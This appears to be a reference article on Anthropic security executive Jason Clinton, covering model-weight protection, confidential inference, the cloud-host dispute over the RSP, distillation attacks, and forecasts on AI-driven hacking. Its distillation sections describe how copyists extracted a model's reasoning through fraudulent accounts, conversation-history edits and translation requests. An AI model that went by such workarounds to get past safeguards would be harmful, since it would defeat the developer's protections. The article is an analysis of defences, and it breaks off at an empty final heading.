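# Jason Clinton on securing frontier model weights and AI in cybersecurity

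## Who Jason Clinton is and why Clinton puts model weights first

Jason Clinton is the deputy chief information security officer of Anthropic, which develops the Claude family of AI models. From April 2023 until the second half of 2025, he was its first chief information security officer (CISO), the executive responsible for protecting a company's computers, data and premises. Since 2023 he has argued publicly that the most capable AI models need protection from theft, that AI will change both attack and defence in computer security, and that AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps, will bring their own security problems once they hold company accounts.

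### Career and roles

Clinton came to AI from conventional security engineering. He spent 11 years at Google. According to a speaker biography from the data company Databricks, he worked on ChromeOS and Android Pay there and most recently led Chrome infrastructure security. On the forum Hacker News, where he posts as jasondclinton, he describes that last job as defending against "APTs" (advanced persistent threats). These are well-resourced intruders, often working for a state, who break in quietly and stay.

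The team Clinton took over at Anthropic was new. Ladish (2024) recalls in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* that in 2022 it had two part-time members, including Ladish. In late 2023, Clinton was one of three senior leaders reporting to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, in a company of roughly 300 people. By February 2024, he led a team of a few dozen.

Anthropic later hired Vitaly Gudanets from Netflix as CISO and kept Clinton as deputy, according to the technology site The Stack. The change most likely came between late July and November 2025. Clinton was still CISO on 24 July 2025, according to OASIS Open's *Anthropic, EY, and Johns Hopkins APL Executives Elected to OASIS Board* (2025). Gudanets joined Netflix in November 2021, according to the Billington CyberSecurity Summit, and left after "nearly four years", according to Hill's *Anthropic Expands Security Team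 With CISO Hire From Netflix*. The event page for Anthropic's 12 May 2026 talk, *Secure the Advantage*, lists Clinton as deputy CISO.

Outside Anthropic, Clinton has been on the board of OASIS Open, a consortium that develops technical standards, since July 2025. OASIS hosts the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project that publishes guidance on building secure AI systems, and Clinton has served on its governing board. Anthropic was a founding member of CoSAI in July 2024, and that summer Clinton explained the coalition's goals to a reporter for Infosecurity Magazine's *#BHUSA* (2024). The AI Security Forum, which brings together specialists in AI, cybersecurity and policy, lists Clinton as an adviser. The think tank RAND thanks Clinton among the experts who contributed ideas to its 2024 study of how to keep AI models from being stolen.

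### One file

A neural network is a very long calculation. It takes in text as numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and uses the result to determine the next piece of text. The model weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Training starts with weights that produce nonsense and adjusts them, in huge runs on specialised chips, until the output is good. The developer then saves the weights to a file, and anyone who has the file can run the model. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* describes weights as the parameters that "encode the core intelligence of an AI", and focuses mainly on frontier models, the most capable at a given time.

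Claude's weights filled a file of about a terabyte when VentureBeat interviewed Clinton in December 2023. A file that size fits on a portable drive and can hold about 500 billion weights in a common format that uses two bytes for each. Clinton reported spending "almost half of my time as a CISO" on protecting "that one file", and said Anthropic put more security resources into it than into anything else.

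Clinton told VentureBeat that the company cared much more about non-proliferation than about intellectual property, which he knew outsiders took to be the reason for protecting model weights. Non-proliferation, a term from nuclear arms control, here means keeping powerful models from people who would misuse them or handle them irresponsibly. They ranged from opportunistic criminals and terrorist groups to well-funded state operations.

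This is a company officer's account of the company's motives. It is hard to check at lower levels of spending, because a company would buy the same security to protect a trade secret as to protect a weapon. Ladish argues that the commercial value of weights gives companies reason to protect them well, but not enough reason to pay for security that would stop the most capable states. Spending more than that commercial value justifies would be better evidence for Clinton's account.

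### The argument and its premises

Clinton has not set the case out step by step. Reconstructed from the interview and from the works around it, it runs as follows:

1. The weights file contains the model's whole capability.
2. Copying the file costs a tiny fraction of what training the model cost.
3. A thief who runs the copy escapes the developer's monitoring and account bans.
4. Future models could do serious harm in the wrong hands.

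If all four hold, protecting the file from theft is among the most useful things an AI company's security team can do, regardless of the file's market value.

Hardly anyone disputes that copying weights is cheap. RAND's reasoning, as VentureBeat quotes it, is that weights embody the computing power, processed training data and algorithmic improvements that went into a model, so a thief obtains all of them at once. The thief still needs chips to run the model, which are a small expense for a state but a larger one for a gang, and running thousands of copies takes a great many chips. The weights also provide only today's model, not the know-how to build the next one. That know-how is a separate target for spies, and RAND (2026) has since extended its framework for weights to the protection of algorithms.

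The claim about loss of control is just as well supported. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but the results of that training are stored in the weights, and anyone who has the weights can undo it with further training. Ladish's research group did this to Llama 2, whose weights Meta had published, for a few hundred dollars. Even Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), who defend open release, accept that developers give up control over downstream use once weights are out. In *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, a Stanford policy brief, they contrast this with closed models, where the developer can still cut off access. They weaken the contrast by adding that the safeguards on closed models were not robust enough to withstand determined attack either.

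### The 2023 dispute over open models

Most of the disagreement in 2023 was about harm from open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Bommasani and colleagues asked how much risk such models add beyond that of closed models or older tools such as search engines. They called this the marginal risk and found the evidence for it "quite limited". Studies had reported that language models could give out dangerous biological information, but the same information was on Wikipedia, and an attacker would still have to produce a pathogen in a laboratory and release it. In cybersecurity, they expected defenders to gain too, since Google had already shown that code models helped find flaws in open-source software. A fraudulent email does its damage through the malware attached to it, and an open model adds little to that. They found better-documented harm in sexual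 images of children and of people who had not consented. The models that generate these images need far less computing power than the large models that licensing proposals were aimed at.

The brief states that limited evidence of risk is not evidence that there is no risk. It also addresses a somewhat different question from Clinton's, which is whether governments should restrict models that developers choose to release. Clinton was talking about the theft of models whose weights had not been released. The marginal-risk test might well have supported the brief's position if applied to a theft of Claude 2 in December 2023, but the case for guarding the weights depended on the models that would follow Claude 2.

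Sella Nevo, a co-author of the RAND study, likewise told VentureBeat that the concern was about future models, and that it seemed "eminently plausible" that models would have significant national security importance within two years. That forecast has held up. The US intelligence community's 2026 threat assessment concluded that other powers' progress in AI was challenging American national security advantages, according to a July 2026 Anthropic statement on open-weight models, evidently written by Amodei. Even in that statement, the narrower fear that a model might help someone make a biological weapon remains a matter of judgement. Amodei wants mandatory testing before release to settle the question.

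William Falcon, chief executive of the software company Lightning AI, also objected. He told VentureBeat that it was "too late" for a company to worry about leaking weights, because capable weights were already free to download, people knew how to train more, and the open-source community was catching up fast. Nicolas Patry, an engineer at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, argued that a model is safer when everyone can inspect it. Engineers have long distrusted "security by obscurity", a defence that works only while outsiders do not know how a system is built.

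Patry's principle is sound for software, but it transfers badly to weights. It is an argument against hiding a system's design, and passwords can stay secret even when the design is public. Volunteers also can't read through 500 billion numbers and correct the bad ones, as they do with code. In the same article, Heather Frase of Georgetown University pointed out that a flaw in an open operating system mostly hurts the people who installed it, while the victims of an open model are more likely to be third parties, such as people whose faces are used in a deepfake scam.

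Clinton agreed with much of what Falcon said, including that the open models of the day "do not pose the biggest risks that we're concerned about". He concluded, in VentureBeat's paraphrase, that it made sense for governments to regulate frontier models first. That answer covers the open models already released but not Falcon's remark about catching up, which has held up better than "too late". If freely available models reach a given level of ability some months after frontier models do, then guarding the weights perfectly delays the spread of that ability only by those months.

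Anthropic's position in 2026 is close to Clinton's reply. In his statement, Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", denies that the company ever sought a ban, and asks for safety tests on all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He disagrees with the Stanford brief about who gains from wide access. He suspects that in biology an attacker with a good enough model could move quickly, while the defence would take years even in the best case, as vaccination against Covid-19 showed.

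### Copying a model without its file

The argument's weakest point is the importance it gives to a single file. Distillation, an ordinary technique, trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. AI companies use it to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models. A competitor can do the same without obtaining the weights, by sending the stronger model many questions in the area of interest and training on the answers.

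Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude on an industrial scale. It attributes more than 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to the three: over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek prompted Claude to reconstruct, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer, which makes excellent training material. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic made these attributions itself, based on network addresses, account data and, in some cases, what other companies had seen.

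These campaigns also suggest that monitoring and bans give a developer less control over its customers than the premise implies, though still more than it has over a thief. The distillers were customers whose activity Anthropic could monitor, but they bought access through resellers who replaced each banned account with a new one. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

Experts disagree about how good distilled copies are. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), a paper on preventing copyists from making use of a model's reasoning, cites work in which distilled models matched and at times surpassed their teachers at a fraction of the cost. It also cites findings that such models often lose the teacher's safety training, so the non-proliferation worry applies to them as it does to stolen weights. Amodei holds that distillation cannot give China capabilities equal to America's, though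 it can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the frontier. Both may be right, since a distilled model can match its teacher on the tasks it was trained on and fall short on others. Stolen weights give the thief the complete model immediately, without those gaps, which remains a good reason to protect weights first.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that the data distillers harvest from Claude had fallen by around 90 to 99 percent. A Reuters report, Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), quotes the company as using a narrower measure than all harvested data. It counts "reasoning tokens", the text in which Claude works through a problem before it answers. Distillers value these tokens more than the answers, and most of the new defences restrict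 access to them. New accounts can no longer edit a conversation's history to get at the reasoning, and a filter blocks requests that try to extract it, such as an instruction to translate earlier reasoning into another language.

A model can still learn a good deal from another model's answers without seeing its full reasoning. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), an article for a Chinese financial news site, reports the results of Anthropic's own tests. A model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming skill, and a model trained on summaries of that reasoning scored 71.8 percent. Hiding the full reasoning lowered the score by less than nine points, though how much of the 71.8 percent came from Claude depends on how well the student model could program before training.

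Distillers will also adapt. *The Distillation Game* (2026) re-examined a leading academic defence that alters a model's reasoning so that other models learn less from it. The defence was substantially weaker against a student model that gave more weight to the most instructive examples than against one that weighted all examples equally. Anthropic's restrictions work differently, so the result does not carry over directly, but distillers have had little time to respond when a fall is measured in the first weeks of a new defence. Anthropic's restrictions are also expensive. 许 says the company has turned away trillions of tokens of paying traffic, and Anthropic concedes that the industry's incentives favour doing nothing. Distillers shut out by one developer can also turn to another's less protected model.

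## How weights can be protected, and from whom

Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) sets out how a laboratory might prevent theft of the weights file itself, which restrictions on distillers do not stop. The company published the post on 25 July 2023, three months after Clinton became CISO. The post names no author, so the recommendations are Anthropic's, though Clinton presumably agreed with them.

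### Two-party control

The post mainly recommends two-party control, under which nobody can access a critical system alone. A second person must approve each request, and access expires after a set time. Anthropic wanted this rule applied to every system that a laboratory uses to develop, train, host or deploy a frontier model, and argued that even a young company could afford it.

Suppose an engineer has to find out why a server holding Claude's weights keeps crashing. Her account can't open it, because nobody has standing access. She files a request with a business reason. Under a plan from October 2024, which Anthropic's page of policy updates (2026) preserves, she also confirms the request with a physical security device, and a colleague approves it. The system then gives her only the permissions the job needs and withdraws them after a set time.

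A thief who has an engineer's password now also needs her security device and has to trick a colleague into approving the request. If the engineer herself is the thief, she needs an accomplice or a colleague who approves requests without reading them. She might also try to avoid needing approval by writing a program that runs on the server and copies the weights. The 2024 plan therefore requires a second person to review all production code.

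Code from outside the company needs checking too, and Anthropic recommended two existing standards for this. The Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), from the US standards agency NIST, is a set of practices for writing and releasing software safely. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) covers the step from source code to finished program. The system that builds a program issues a signed record of the source code it used and the exact file it produced. Whoever receives the file can compute its digital fingerprint and compare it with the record. For an AI model, such records can form what Anthropic calls a chain of custody, from the training code to the weights to the server, so that anyone checking a deployed model can trace it back to the company that developed it.

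These records protect mainly against tampering, although a tampered library is also one way to steal weights. They are probably weaker for models than for ordinary programs, even though Anthropic wrote that producing and deploying a model is "almost identical" to building and deploying software. A suspicious customer can rebuild a program from its source and compare the results, but repeating a frontier training run would be extremely expensive and unlikely to produce exactly the same weights.

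Anthropic first wanted governments to set purchasing rules. A 2021 executive order had led to security requirements for software that the US government buys, and software companies spent heavily on meeting the SSDF to keep their federal contracts. Anthropic proposed using purchasing rules in the same way to require two-party control and secure development at both AI and cloud companies. Many frontier developers rent their computers from the big US cloud companies, so a purchasing rule would work much like a general regulation and could take effect sooner. Anthropic also wanted governments to treat frontier AI somewhat like critical infrastructure, a category that includes financial services, so that laboratories and agencies would share information about attackers. Three years later, Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026), a proposal for legislation, listed the theft of weights first in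 its definition of a "critical safety incident".

### Limits on outgoing data

An attacker who finds a flaw in the software may bypass two-party control, but still has to move a very large file out, and a small part of it is of little use. Keri Warr, a security engineer at Anthropic, therefore proposed routing all traffic between a cluster of computers and the outside world through a gateway that caps the rate at which data can leave. Foresight Institute's *2024 AGI* (2024) summarises the May 2024 talk in which Warr made this proposal.

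A terabyte is 8 trillion bits. At one megabit (a million bits) per second, a one-terabyte file takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days, to transfer out. At one gigabit per second, it takes a little over two hours.

Such a cap is practical because a language model's legitimate output is small. One megabit per second is enough for about 30,000 tokens of plain text a second, at roughly four bytes per token. But a busy service needs a higher cap, and a thief can finish sooner by compressing the file or using several network exits at once. The cap mostly delays a theft, which helps only if somebody notices the leak before the whole file is out. It also doesn't stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building.

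Anthropic has since limited outbound traffic as part of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of stricter protections that it introduced with Claude Opus 4, according to *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, May 2025).

### RAND's security levels

How much protection is enough depends on who the thief is. RAND's 2024 study grades the security of weights by the attackers it should be able to stop:

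| Level | Attackers that the protection should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts with moderate effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking organisations in their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states, when the theft is a top priority for them |

Laboratories generally do not publish their security level. In *Security*, a talk posted on 30 May 2025, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, that a few might be starting on SL4, and that some were well behind. Thiergart co-leads a task force of about 40 people that aims to make SL5 available to American laboratories within three years, but the estimate is informal and now a year and a half old. Thiergart also left open whether a laboratory could serve a model to customers under SL5,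 which may require cutting systems off from outside networks.

### The dispute over cloud providers

Much of Claude runs on other companies' computers. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (Habryka, 2025), Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, argued that this probably put Anthropic in breach of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which ties the safeguards it must have to the capabilities of its models. He reasoned that weights can be no safer than the companies hosting them.

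The RSP then in force said that ASL-3 should leave Anthropic "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", and it counted corporate espionage teams among those attackers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all host Claude, in what appear to be ordinary data centres. An executive at one of them could order a team to copy the weights out of a server's memory, or to divert a new copy of the model to a different machine and alter the access logs. Habryka thought a competent team with unlimited physical access would manage this without much difficulty, and he objected that Anthropic had promised protection it did not have. He did not think Anthropic was being especially reckless, and he put the chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk in the following year at about 6 percent.

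Clinton replied publicly that Anthropic extends ASL-3 protections to all its deployment environments, "and cloud environments are no different". He said the company had made no exceptions for the hosts Habryka named, and that he could not discuss specific partnerships. Habryka then asked whether Clinton was confident that a host could not extract the weights even with a senior executive's backing. By Habryka's account, Clinton answered in a brief email that the RSP update of 14 May 2025 addressed the concern because it excluded sophisticated insiders. The policy defined these as insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process model weights.

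That answer works only if an executive at Google can count as an insider at Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended this reading in the replies. He counted anyone with authorised access as an insider, whoever employs them, and cited a definition from the US cybersecurity agency CISA in support. He thought fewer such people worked at Anthropic's partners than at Anthropic. Habryka objected that the policy's test was access to the machines, and estimated that this would cover 2,000 to 3,000 people. He and the people he consulted had assumed the number was 50 to 100.

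Habryka has the better case on the wording. One reason the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives for the May 2025 update is that "the relatively small number of employees who might be capable of model theft" hardly affects the risk. The changelog does not mention hosts. The timing was also awkward, since the update took effect eight days before Anthropic announced ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4. RAND expects SL3 to deal with insiders, so the exclusion left ASL-3 short of that level on this point.

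Karnofsky's case is stronger on the danger posed by stolen weights. His main worry about models of that generation was terrorists acting alone or in small groups, and Microsoft having a copy of Claude would do little to help them get a weapon. That fits Clinton's argument that Anthropic guards weights to prevent proliferation. Karnofsky's reasoning fits less well if a technician at a cloud company steals the weights for somebody else, and the May 2025 update also put insiders working for a state out of scope.

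Karnofsky said he would push for clearer wording, but Anthropic has since removed the passage. Version 3.4 of the RSP, in force since 8 July 2026, no longer classifies attackers as in scope or out of scope. Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections. Being "highly protected" against most thieves is now something the company hopes and expects to achieve, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), a public list of safety goals.

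Anthropic recommends that the whole industry reach roughly SL4 for more dangerous models, meaning those that could replace the few world-class experts needed to develop a new biological weapon or that could automate AI research. The company says it can't commit to following these recommendations unilaterally. For models that automate research, it adds that developers bound by a common safety regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their weights. Under such a regime, Habryka's scenario would be explicitly out of scope, at least for hosts that had joined. Until then, outsiders have no list of attackers to check Anthropic's security against.

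### Confidential inference

Running the model differently might stop a dishonest host, but better wording would not. Ordinary encryption protects the weights in storage and in transit, but a chip has to decrypt them before it can use them. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but they are far too slow. *OpenPcc (2026)*, a paper on private AI services, cites one that generates about 0.2 tokens per second. Confidential inference decrypts the weights only inside hardware that the host can't look into.

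Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how to build such a system. Pattern Labs is a security company that has since renamed itself Irregular. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote RAND's study, according to Irregular. In outline, the design works like this:

1. The model's owner encrypts the weights and stores the encrypted file with the host. A key management service, which guards keys and enforces rules on their use, holds the key.
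2. The host starts a trusted execution environment (TEE) on a server. This is a hardware-isolated area that even the server's operating system and operator cannot read. Debugging tools do not work inside it, and the program there can communicate only through a narrow channel.
3. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the code it has loaded and signs it. This signed proof is called an attestation. It includes a new public key, whose private half stays inside the TEE.
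4. The key management service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved code. If both are correct, it encrypts the weights' key with the TEE's public key and sends it. The host passes the message along but cannot open it.
5. The program in the TEE decrypts the weights, loads the model and computes answers to users' prompts.

If the host swaps in a program that copies the weights, the fingerprint changes and the key management service does not release the key. Users can also encrypt their prompts so that the TEE can read them but the host cannot.

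Large models do most of their arithmetic on accelerators such as graphics processors (GPUs), which are separate from the main processor, so the protected area has to include them. Some accelerators, such as Nvidia's H100, have built-in protection that lets them decrypt weights in their own private memory, switch off measuring tools that might leak information, and produce their own attestation. With these accelerators, the main processor either passes along encrypted data that it cannot read or runs a second TEE with an encrypted link to the accelerator.

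An owner can also connect an accelerator without these features to a TEE on the main processor. The hardware blocks other programs from accessing the accelerator, but the weights travel to it unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this approach "not airtight". It is weakest against someone with physical access to the wiring, such as a host.

Frontier models usually need many accelerators, and the paper excludes the connections between them from its scope. The evidence on overhead comes from much smaller models. *OpenPcc* reports that a prototype running a model with 8 billion weights on an H100 added only a single-digit percentage to the GPU's computing time, not counting the slowdown from the protected hardware itself.

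### What the owner still has to trust

The owner still has to trust whoever controls the key. The most convenient choice is the host's own key management service, but then the host could in principle use the key. A thief who took over the owner's administrator account with the host could also change the rules for using the key and decrypt the weights. The owner can instead run a separate key management service, which is hard to build well, or keep the key inside the TEE. RAND requires a key inside the TEE for SL4 and SL5.

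The program inside the TEE must also be trustworthy, since it handles the decrypted weights. Attestation proves which program is running, but the program may still have flaws. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want every party to be able to inspect the source code and confirm that the finished program was built from it. They also warn that if the owner retires a flawed version but forgets to withdraw its permission to obtain the key, an attacker can start it again.

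Gloria Z (2026) explains in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that engineers designed TEEs mainly to withstand software attacks. A data-centre employee with physical access to the machine may still be able to extract information, which is why cameras and locked cages matter. Anyone who obtains a chipmaker's signing keys could forge attestations, and customers can do little to check how a chip was designed and made. Confidential inference would thus make Habryka's scenario much harder, but a determined host with hardware specialists would still have some chance of success. RAND's requirements for SL4 and above include protection against physical attack.

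At those levels, the owner may also want to keep the weights secret from its own staff from the start of training. That would deal with the sophisticated insiders whom Anthropic excluded in 2025, but training would have to happen inside TEEs as well, and the 2025 paper does not cover how to do that.

Anthropic does not appear to have deployed the full design. *OpenPcc* describes the company's paper as a high-level overview without a deployable implementation, whereas Apple and Google already run private AI services on their own versions of the technology. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), in February 2026 the company was considering a study of whether it could use confidential computing throughout a model's development. By April it had chosen two other projects, a small mock-up of a research environment under extreme security and a way to verify that an output came from a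 particular set of weights. Such verification helps to detect tampering but does not keep the weights secret.

Anthropic reported on 19 October 2026 that the verification prototype was running on its production systems and that it planned to run models in isolated environments "in the near future". An isolated environment restricts connections to the outside, which a company can do without TEEs. Anthropic is also building its own data centres. It will not depend on another company's guards and technicians there, but it will have to provide physical security itself, which it added to its goals in the same update.

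## How Clinton expects AI to change attack and defence

In his forecasts, Clinton assumes that developers will keep training models with more computing power ("compute") and that the models will keep getting smarter as a result. In *Securing the AI-Powered Future*, a talk in Las Vegas, Clinton (2025) said that training compute had grown roughly fourfold a year since 1957, the year of the perceptron, an early neural network. The abstract of his talk at the Confidential Computing Summit (2025) gives the same rate for the past 70 years.

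That rate can't hold for the whole period. Fourfold annual growth from 1957 to 2025 would multiply compute by 4^68, or about 10^41. Even if training the first perceptron had taken a single arithmetic operation, a 2025 model would have needed 10^41 operations, while the largest training runs that year took around 10^26. Fourfold growth fits the years since about 2010 much better. Clinton's forecasts reach only a few years ahead, so the shorter record is enough to support them. At that rate, compute grows 16-fold in two years and about 1,000-fold in five.

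The link between compute and hacking skill is less certain. Scaling laws are patterns researchers have observed in how a model's accuracy at predicting text improves with compute. They don't show when a model will gain a particular skill, such as breaking into a network. Clinton's forecast also relies on current models helping to develop their successors. He told the Las Vegas audience that Claude Opus was training the next model and that Claude Sonnet was helping to build the environments in which it practised. He expected the pace to last at least two more years, until the second half of 2027.

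### From monthly to daily patches

Microsoft releases most of its patches, which are updates that repair flaws in software, once a month on what the industry calls Patch Tuesday. In late 2023, Clinton predicted to VentureBeat that "a year, maybe two years from now" the world would move from this routine to one "where everybody's doing patches every day". He worried that attackers would find flaws far more easily than before.

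Patches also help attackers, who can compare the old version of a program with the new one and see what the company repaired. Customers who have not installed the patch are then exposed, and AI gives them less time to install it. Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos in April 2026 but withheld it from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Satnam Narang of the security company Tenable told Krebs on Security (2026) that the model's preview version produced demonstration attacks for 13 of 14 known flaws rated "less likely" or "unlikely" to be exploited.

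Clinton's two years ended in December 2025 without daily patching becoming the norm. In January 2026, only 9 percent of firms patched critical flaws within 24 hours, according to BriefGlance's *80% of Firms Missing 24-Hour Patch Window Hit by Known Vulnerability Attacks*, which summarises a survey of 900 security leaders. In the survey, 77 percent of firms that patched within a day were still breached, compared with 97 percent of those that took four to seven days. The faster firms may also have been better run in other ways, so patching speed may not explain the whole difference.

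Microsoft still released patches monthly in November 2026, but the releases had grown much larger. According to Krebs's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026), the company averaged around 100 patches a month in late 2025. It released more than 1,400 in October 2026 and 1,093 in November, and credits AI with helping to find so many flaws. In *A note on this month's Patch Tuesday* (2026), Microsoft keeps the monthly schedule for software that customers run on their own machines, but tells them to expect more urgent releases in between. It updates its cloud services continuously, often without customers having to do anything.

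Other companies, including Adobe, Cisco, Mozilla and Oracle, now ship updates more often. Adobe moved to two releases a month in July 2026. The security publication teiss reported in 2026 on a round table participant whose organisation was moving to fortnightly patches and preparing for daily ones. Clinton correctly predicted the cause and direction of this change, but his date was at least a year too early.

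It is also doubtful that everybody should patch everything daily. Software makers and researchers had registered some 95,000 flaws in 2026 by early November. In that time, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added 217 to its list of flaws that attackers are known to have used, about one for every 440 registered. The list omits attacks that nobody has noticed, and AI may raise the share, but for now a company gains more by fixing those few quickly than by rushing to fix all the others. Even when attackers are already using a flaw, the deadline for fixing it can be generous. *Microsoft’s Patch Tuesday surpasses 1,000 bugs for second month in a row* (Greig, 2026) reports that CISA gave federal agencies until the end of November, almost three weeks, to repair one such flaw in Outlook, which a researcher had found using Claude.

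### Expert attacks by amateurs

In Las Vegas, Clinton argued that the differences between classes of attackers were disappearing, because AI gives people with little skill access to expert work. He asked the audience to imagine a "script kiddie", an amateur who runs other people's tools, spending $100 on access to a model and carrying out an attack as complex as the one on Colonial Pipeline. In May 2021, criminals broke into Colonial Pipeline's computers and demanded a ransom, and the company shut down the largest fuel pipeline in the United States for several days.

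Clinton was describing a hypothetical ("if"), not reporting something an amateur had done. The attack in his example was also less demanding than it sounds, because the criminals got in with a stolen password through an old remote-access account that had no second login step. The skilled work came afterwards, when they moved through the network, copied data and encrypted machines.

AI had begun to take over that later work when Clinton spoke. He cited cases that Anthropic had published a few weeks earlier, including one in which an attacker automated the malware and the steps of a ransomware attack. In April 2026, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, described a Chinese espionage operation in which AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the actions autonomously, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mythos remains a mystery as security world faces rising threats* (2026). That case is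 strong evidence that AI can automate attacks, but weak evidence about what amateurs can do with it, since spies already know how to break into networks. AsiaOne's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026), which is closer to Clinton's claim, reports that by September 2026 elaborate cyberattacks no longer required sophisticated skills and lone individuals could pose threats that had previously been out of their reach.

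A repeat of the Colonial Pipeline attack would need no new technique, and Clinton argued that it would come to require few resources. Established defences would still be useful. A second login step, for example, would stop most thieves who have only a password.

### AI checks throughout development

Clinton's answer to cheaper attacks is to put AI checks at every stage of software development, to find each flaw before an attacker does. A model looks for flaws while an engineer writes the code, and again when the engineer submits it for review. Once the program is running on a test system, a model attacks it as an outside intruder would, without seeing the code.

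Code review, in which a colleague reads and approves a change, is the standard protection against mistakes and rogue engineers. Clinton guessed that human review was "maybe 25% effective", since many reviewers approve whatever looks too complicated to read. A model that reached 50 percent would be an obvious improvement.

Suppose that a program contains 100 flaws, and that human review catches 25 percent of them and a model catches 50 percent. If a company uses both and their errors are independent, the model catches half of the 75 flaws that the human missed, and 37.5 get through on average. This result depends heavily on independence. If the human catches only flaws that the model also catches, 50 get through, compared with 25 if the two catch entirely different flaws.

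The checks may not be independent of the code. Clinton estimated that Claude was writing 80 to 90 percent of all code at Anthropic. A model that misses a type of flaw may write it into the code and then approve it in review. An attacker using another developer's model might find the flaw, so a company has some reason to check its code with models from more than one developer.

Both percentages are guesses, but the lower one suggests a weakness in Anthropic's own security. The company's 2024 plan for protecting model weights relies on a second person reviewing all production code. If reviewers miss three-quarters of honest mistakes, they will probably miss at least that share of the flaws that a colleague hides on purpose. Clinton's argument for AI review therefore also applies to protecting the weights.

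His calculations also leave out false alarms and the work of fixing flaws. The data-protection company Rubrik scanned its own code with Mythos Preview for a month. It flagged so many potential problems that Rubrik rebuilt its review process rather than hire more reviewers, according to SiliconANGLE's *A month with Anthropic’s Mythos left Rubrik rethinking remediation* (2026). A check that finds half the flaws is much less useful if engineers don't have time to deal with them.

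Security teams will also have more code to check. Clinton recalled a recruiter at Anthropic, an English graduate who had never programmed, sending the security team a script written with Claude's help and asking what to do with it. He thought companies would increasingly write such tools instead of buying them, which would give attackers fewer outside suppliers to break into. He expected companies to keep buying products that depend on data only the seller has, such as software that detects attacks on employees' computers. But a bought tool comes from people who maintain it, and it was not obvious what the security team should do with the recruiter's script.

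### The forecasts of June 2026

At the Confidential Computing Summit in June 2026, Clinton gave dates for both the danger and its end. *Anthropic: The Defender Advantage* (2026), a report on the talk by the trade site Converge Digest, paraphrases him as saying that Mythos's skill at attacking software was an unintended result of training it to code better. Anthropic had used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever leads to success. Clinton expected every major model to reach a similar level eventually.

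The explanation is plausible, because finding a flaw takes much the same understanding of a program as repairing one, so a developer can't easily improve one skill without the other. Results from another company's model also support the explanation. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in two of ten attempts, according to ITPro's *Why patching velocity matters as Claude Mythos supercharges vulnerability discovery*. Schneier on Security's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) calls Mythos "a real but incremental step". If so, it would be easier for others to match.

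Clinton's next forecast was that open-weight models would have such skills in 7 to 10 months. About 18 very hard months would follow, according to quotes posted online on 13 June. They probably come from a session on 9 June in which Clinton discussed Mythos with an executive of Rubrik (2026). Finally, in 2 to 5 years, software would stop shipping with security flaws. Counted from June 2026, the forecasts give these dates:

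| Forecast | Date |
|---|---|
| Open-weight models match Mythos's cyber skills | January to April 2027 |
| The very hard period ends | Mid to late 2028 |
| Software stops shipping security flaws | Mid-2028 to mid-2031 |

By Clinton's dates, flawless new software arrives at best just as the hard period ends and at worst almost three years later. If there is such a gap, his published remarks do not explain what would make defenders' work easier during it.

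The first row depends on how one reads "7 to 10 months". Converge Digest describes it both as a wait, counted from the talk, and as the lag between open-weight models and the best closed ones. If it is a lag counted from Mythos's announcement in April 2026, open-weight models would match Mythos between November 2026 and February 2027, two months earlier than if it is a wait. The difference matters more over the long run, because a recurring lag would give defenders a new head start with every frontier model, not just this one. Neither period was over in early December 2026, so it is too soon to call the forecast wrong.

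Like Clinton, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, expected trouble soon. That same June, it warned that AI models specialised for cyberattacks were only months away, according to Fadilpašić (2026) in *'Act now'*. Converge Digest reports that Clinton told the summit AI-assisted attacks were already an established part of the threat, and pointed to intrusions in Southeast Asia attributed to groups linked to China. He may have updated his dates at a Melbourne conference on 16 October, but the entry for his session in CyberCon's *Anthropic CISO session with Jason Clinton* (2026) contains only a short biography.

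### A permanent advantage with a single point of failure

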